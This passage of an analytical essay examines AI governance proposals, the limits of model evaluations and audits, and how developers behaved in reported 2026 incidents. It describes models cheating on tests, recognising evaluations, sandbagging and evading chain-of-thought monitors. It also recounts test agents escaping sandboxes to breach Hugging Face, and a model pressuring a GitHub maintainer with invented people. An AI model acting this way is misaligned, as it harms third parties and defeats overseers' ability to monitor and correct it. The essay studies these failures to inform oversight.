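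The decline is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at once. The draft lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but that body can only respond to advances it knows about.

A group could also split a training run between many small sites, each under the 16-chip limit. Ten such sites would reach the cap in about six months if they lost no speed by working together. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task or have fast connections, so this would be illegal wherever the chips were. Slow connections have made distributed training inefficient, which helps the rule work in practice, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make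 any threshold harder to maintain.

### Restricting research

MIRI would address both problems by restricting research as well as computing power. Its draft would stop work on more capable general AI and on methods that undermine verification, such as decentralised training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a cap effective.

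A limit on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas work at scale.

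Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. For secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He would protect informants and pay them, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects. For known AI companies, he prefers automatic code review, which could alert inspectors to forbidden work without showing them everything else. Inspectors could also check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A group that had secretly invented a method could not then use it in monitored data centres, which hold most of the computing power.

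The number of people to watch is fairly small, in the thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. He guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, the researchers who carried on would be the most determined, and AI systems could do more and more of their work.

### Countries that refuse or cheat

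A halt by one country would delay development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if both countries stopped but did nothing about others. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, denies chips to non-members, and punishes violations.

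Supporters often compare this to nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues recognise that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because they think a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Their draft therefore lets members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project. That threat is credible against a small country with one known data centre, but much less so against the United States and China, which lead the coalition, because attacking a secret project in either country would mean attacking a nuclear power.

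The treaty therefore depends on whether the two governments want it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. There has since been some movement toward such measures. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Reporting accidents to each other could build some of the trust that inspections would need, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

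### Power in the hands of the enforcers

A body that can inspect data centres, approve training runs and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and every other country that joined would have to accept limits those two control.

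Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit the risk of abuse by defining the enforcers' powers narrowly, making them transparent and sharing control among several countries.

The reply is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but less so to others, because the surveillance would begin when the treaty took effect, even if no one was close to building a superintelligence. The veto would prevent either of the two leaders from using the council against the other, but it would do little to protect a researcher in either country whose own government wants to silence her.

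### Benefits forgone

MIRI's draft would also have major drawbacks even if every country complied. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They try to reduce the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by allowing exemptions for specialised systems, such as a medical model that exceeds the cap under supervision. But a cap on general models would still prevent whatever those models might have contributed to medicine and other sciences, and exemptions cannot cover discoveries that nobody has foreseen.

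Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the cost, since governments regulate nuclear plants strictly to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. That conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts the 10%. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

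## Can evaluations and audits show that a model is safe?

The positions described so far rely on tests to different degrees. A law that makes developers evaluate their models may be enough if the tests reliably reveal danger, because managers, customers and officials can then act on a bad result. If dangerous models often pass, a good result is weak evidence of safety, and an approval regime built on the same tests will let those models through. MIRI's cap on training computation depends on tests much less, because it applies whatever a test would find. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) calls evaluations the empirical backbone of AI governance, from companies' voluntary policies to the EU's AI Act.

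Tests can mislead for three reasons. It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. And a test just before release doesn't cover earlier use inside the company or later changes to the model.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test misses 10 of them. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or 1.2%. If the test caught only 30% of the dangerous models, 35 of them would pass and the chance would be 35 in 890, or 3.9%.

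| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Chance that a failing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 30% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 45 | 855 | 5% | 5% |

The better test cuts the danger by about three quarters, and the weaker one by only about a fifth. A test that catches 10% of dangerous models is useless here, because it also flags 10% of safe ones. Even with the better test, most of the models that fail are safe, so a regulator that blocked every model that failed would hold back 95 safe models to stop 40 dangerous ones.

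These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many dangerous models a real test misses, because finding out would require knowing which of the models that passed are dangerous. Whether 1.2% is low enough also depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for a model that could leak customers' data, but not for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Showing that a model can't do something

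If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it has the skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have stopped too early, given it poor tools or asked in the wrong way.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much a test can underestimate a model by stopping it too early. AISI gave models different limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In its set of short hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

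A test with a small token budget is most likely to miss a model's ability to do the hardest tasks, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could succeed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. When results level off like this, testers can be more confident that they didn't stop too early, although better tools or instructions might still have changed the result. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest informative budget for each test.

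A test also becomes less useful when models complete nearly all of it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the hacking set, which take a person up to 12 hours. UK AISI could tell that both models were far better than earlier ones, but it couldn't tell how much harder the tasks could get before the models failed.

Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol cheated often, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depended on how it scored the cheating.

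| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The last interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. None of the three methods of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring cheating as failure can underestimate the model. Scoring cheating as success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

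METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to narrow the horizon to between 75 and 350 minutes and judge the model a low-risk improvement. Cheating extends beyond Sol. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

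### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the model always rates a test as more test-like than real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

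The scores are approximate because the "real" records came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic, and because the models' answers depended partly on which model had written the record. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked. They regard this as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly. They did not study whether models act on what they recognise.

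The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that some open-weight models do. They may aim to pass, or they may comply more readily with a harmful request because it seems to have no real consequences. When Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internal activity, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

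Other researchers found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all.

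The findings conflict less than they seem to, because deleting a sentence in which a model mentions a test doesn't necessarily remove whatever led it to write the sentence, whereas Anthropic changed the model's internal activity directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely in tests without ever mentioning one. If so, counting the models' remarks will miss some of the effect. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

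Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5% when it did not. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

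To check how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues took everyday programming tasks that AISI staff had given to an AI assistant and reran them in the simulation. When shown an original and its copy, the best model picked out the copy only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But the models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests more often than real work. Some of this may be unavoidable, because an unusual, high-stakes task that a model would rarely meet in practice gives it good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

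Suppose, in the invented example, that the test still catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, but none of those that do. If five in eight dangerous models recognise the test, it catches 80% of the other three-eighths, or 30% of all dangerous models. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then rises from 1.2% to 3.9%, even though the test hasn't changed.

### Reading a model's reasoning

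Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read this chain of thought for signs that a model suspects a test, is cheating or is underperforming on purpose. This check has become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

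OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Because Astra was acting under instruction, these results don't show that it does such things on its own initiative. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes this as an indication that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's standard evaluations also showed the decrease in monitorability, so the decrease doesn't depend on instructions to evade monitors.

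OpenAI adds that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra. We can't tell from the number of flags alone whether Astra behaves better, the monitors miss a larger share of its misbehaviour, or both. After testing Sol in June, METR had warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

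Future model designs may make it harder to show that a model is safe. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concerns about looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method so far that humans could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping that reasoning readable.

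### What a test before release misses

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside auditors may not know about a company's internal deployments, although these can make up a large part of its risk. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, and it monitors the model afterwards. These measures provide some oversight of internal use, but OpenAI sets the evaluation and decides whether the model has passed.

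After release, developers update models and the software around them, and people find new uses for the models. An audit conclusion that was accurate at the time can become misleading within days or weeks. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can also retrain the model. In October, UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training.

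A model can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. AISI's results imply that a user with a larger token budget can do more with the same model, and tokens are getting cheaper. A test that gave the model as many tokens as a criminal could afford last year may underestimate what that criminal can do with the model next year.

Evaluators can't answer some questions by testing a finished model. To find out whether successive models are becoming better behaved or only better at evading their monitors, an outsider would have to follow their training and see how they behave inside the company. METR says that checking this requires deep access to internal systems and is impossible in a traditional evaluation before release.

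### What evaluations have caught

These limits make a good result less informative, but a bad result can still be very informative. A test that elicits a dangerous skill shows that the skill exists, even if the test misses many others. AISI's hacking exercises showed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the previous trend. OpenAI classified Astra at its highest level of hacking capability and strengthened the model's protections before releasing it. Testers can also catch bad behaviour. In September, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

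Repeated testing also appears to have improved safeguards. The technology news site DIGIT reports that AISI's red teams once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards that hold for several hours will stop many casual users, though perhaps not a determined group.

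Sol's bad behaviour, including its cheating, was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected it, recorded incidents inside the company and shared them. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

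This record is a good argument for requiring tests, even if one doubts that passing them can ever show convincingly that a model is safe. It supports using tests to detect danger more than to certify safety. Under an approval regime, officials would also need evidence that the model is safe, and where the tests were inconclusive, the developer would have to supply other evidence in its safety case.

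### How much access an auditor needs

An audit can draw on more than test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest it checks for deliberate deception. The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

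| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Skills that are hard to elicit; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training records; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
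| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that companies, governments and donors start investing soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Those sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so access, methods and qualified staff are bigger obstacles than money.

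METR's evaluation of Sol was closest to AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model and to its unedited chain of thought, and answered questions about the model's risks. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

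Higher levels would help with each of the three limits. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, examine the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they see new training runs and internal deployments as they happen, and a certificate lapses when something important changes. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even well-funded cheating must fail, such as an agreement between the United States and China. A treaty like MIRI's would need roughly that level of confidence, but the paper considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026.

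A second check helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. In the invented example, 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass the better test. If an auditor then catches 80% of those dangerous models, and again wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, 2 dangerous models get through and the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls to about 0.3%. But if the 10 models passed the first test because they recognised it as a test, and they recognise the auditor's test too, all 10 get through and the chance stays above 1%. An auditor who studies a model's internals or its record in real use is therefore likely to add more than one who runs more tests of a similar kind.

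The levels mostly measure how far an auditor must trust the company, not how well anyone understands the model. The paper lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. A company can give its auditors everything they ask for and still release a dangerous model if neither the company nor the auditors know how to make the dangerous behavior appear in a test.

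## Do developers keep to the practices when it costs them?

Even a good evaluation achieves nothing if the developer skips it or ignores the result because a rival is about to release a better model. A simple game with two developers shows why this might happen, and the events of 2026 show how closely real companies match its predictions.

### The competition argument as a game

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model that needs several more months of safety work. Each must decide whether to delay its release. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

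| | B delays | B does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A does not delay | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by going ahead. Either way, A gets 1 more by going ahead, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have got by delaying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

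A penalty can reverse the result. With a penalty of 2 for going ahead, A gets 2 instead of 4 when B delays, and -1 instead of 1 when B also goes ahead, so delaying is better for A in both cases. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if it is certain. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

The game leaves out several things that might make a company wait even without a regulator. A rushed release could damage its reputation, and researchers who care about safety could leave for a competitor. If either loss would lower the company's payoff by more than 1, it works like a penalty.

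The same companies also face each other again with every new model. Suppose each company delays in every round until the other goes ahead, and then never delays again. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. A company does better by keeping to the arrangement if, after each round, there is more than a one-in-three chance of another. The arrangement fails if neither company can see what the other is doing, or if one expects to win so decisively that later rounds won't matter. It might also be illegal. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

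The game applies best to practices that can delay a model, so those are the ones to watch. It applies less well to publishing a safety framework, which takes little time and gives nothing away to a rival, so developers have little reason to avoid it.

### What outside scorers have found

In July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using the US school scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. A year earlier, the Index gave the top three 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. All three scores rose slightly, but the indicators changed between the two editions, so the companies may not have improved.

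The reviewers were more critical of how companies had changed their earlier promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they accused companies of "moving the goalposts" and thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. Its reviewers relied largely on public documents and on what companies told them, so a company can raise its grade by writing better policies. The institute publishes the index to put companies' reputations at stake, which is one of the things the game leaves out.

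The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, covers only what companies disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in the third edition, for 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, close to the 2023 average of 37. New indicators and newly included companies such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

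Gray Swan, a safety startup, launched a tracker in December 2026 that tests the models themselves, which neither index does. One of its measures is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer could not have predicted that last rate from Google DeepMind's third place for its policies. But another of the company's models, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, so the ranking depends heavily on the test.

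### Two decisions by Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do safety research. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

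This reasoning closely matches the game. A company that is well ahead can wait without losing its position, while one that is level with its rivals would get 0 if it waited. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have set it back most and kept less demanding ones. In its defence, it did so openly, and a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep is worse than none because outsiders may rely on it. A law that required every major developer to pause in the same circumstances would answer much of Anthropic's objection, though not the part about developers beyond the law's reach.

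The second decision is harder to explain by competition. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let UK AISI test the model before launch, although it had given similar American organisations access. Anthropic gave no public reason. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers, and that TNW had not independently verified the FT's report.

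Anthropic probably had a reason besides saving time, because it still went through the American tests. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so at least one direct competitor could tolerate the delay. The June export controls may have made Anthropic wary of sharing the new model abroad, but that is a guess. Anthropic still did some work with AISI, and in October the two published a joint review of an incident involving Mythos 5.

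### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agreed practices failing, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports about it on 26 August.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet and one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the attacking, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

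Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave notes for each other on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, and could reach the internet through flaws in it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

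In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

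OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
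| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents found a new way onto the internet | No response reported before 19 July |
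| 19 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's systems and set off an alert | Stopped the test and linked the agents to the attack the next day |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had several of the agreed practices in place. ExploitGym was itself an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had security monitoring, an incident response plan, an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee on safety. But in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise how important the message board was, although other staff had seen it. An audit before deployment would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't going to deploy the research model.

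Nothing in OpenAI's report shows that staff kept the test running to stay ahead of a rival. They seem to have misjudged the danger. The game doesn't allow for that mistake, since its players know what they are choosing. A fine would help with this kind of failure only if the prospect of it led companies to improve their monitoring.

### What would have prevented the attack

Most of the stronger measures would have come too late or covered the wrong thing. A licence before release would not have applied to a model that was never meant for release. Quarterly risk summaries like those New York will require would have been too slow, since only six days separated the discovery of a compromised server from the attack. A federal power to shut models down is of little use when nobody knows a model needs shutting down. MIRI's cap on training would almost certainly have ruled out the research model,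 but also the other frontier models.

The most promising rule would be a binding one for tests inside the company. If a model broke out of its test environment, the developer would have to stop the test and could restart it only when an independent inspector agreed that the escape route was closed. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken over a server. Under this rule, it could not have decided alone to resume two days later. But an inspector who had heard no more about the message board than OpenAI's leaders might have approved the restart, so the rule would also need to give the inspector access to the agents' records.

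Compulsory monitoring of internal tests might also have worked. OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to read its agents' chain of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. Still, monitoring has an advantage over giving internal models the same safeguards as public ones, because it can be done without interfering with a test of hacking ability, which safeguards that block hacking would spoil.

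The outside investigation also had limits that a legal requirement could remove. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

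### Other escapes during tests

Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. ITPro traced the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Irregular, an outside firm that tests models. Hiring outside testers is one of the agreed practices, but it adds another place from which a dangerous model can escape.

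In another test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes the reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the test from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 often went ahead even after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

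OpenAI has found more cases since July. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company's agents had probed US government sites. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI deserves credit for these warnings, but they show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated lapse.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers have also held back when no law required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs resumed. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays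 to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because of the attack and because Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. A framework written before such models existed may well need changing, but a company has the strongest reason to loosen its rules when they are about to restrict what it can do. Outsiders should therefore compare the two versions closely.

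Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It launched Mythos 5.1 the next day, so the pause delayed that release only briefly, if at all.

OpenAI's second pause followed a much smaller incident. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the problem but still stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October.

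OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that developers can hold back voluntarily before any harm occurs. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. OpenAI waited even though, in the game, a developer that waits while its rival goes ahead gets the worst result.

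One explanation is that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had more to lose from a second attack by one of its models. It could have lost customers, staff and its remaining goodwill in Washington, where the AI Kill Switch Act was already before Congress. Supporters of voluntary practices can credit OpenAI's concern for its reputation, while supporters of regulation can credit the threat of a law. Both probably played a part, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

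The two training pauses were also much shorter than the game's delay of several months. They show that OpenAI would give up a week or two of training after a security failure, but not that it would let a competitor get half a year ahead. The delay to the Astra line may have been longer, though Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

Developers mostly showed restraint only after harm had occurred. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. In September, it stopped training for 11 days because a model had reached the internet. The company had become much more cautious, but only after its agents had attacked somebody else. The record may make developers look better or worse than they are, since a company gets no headlines for quietly delaying a model after a bad test or for quietly ignoring the result.

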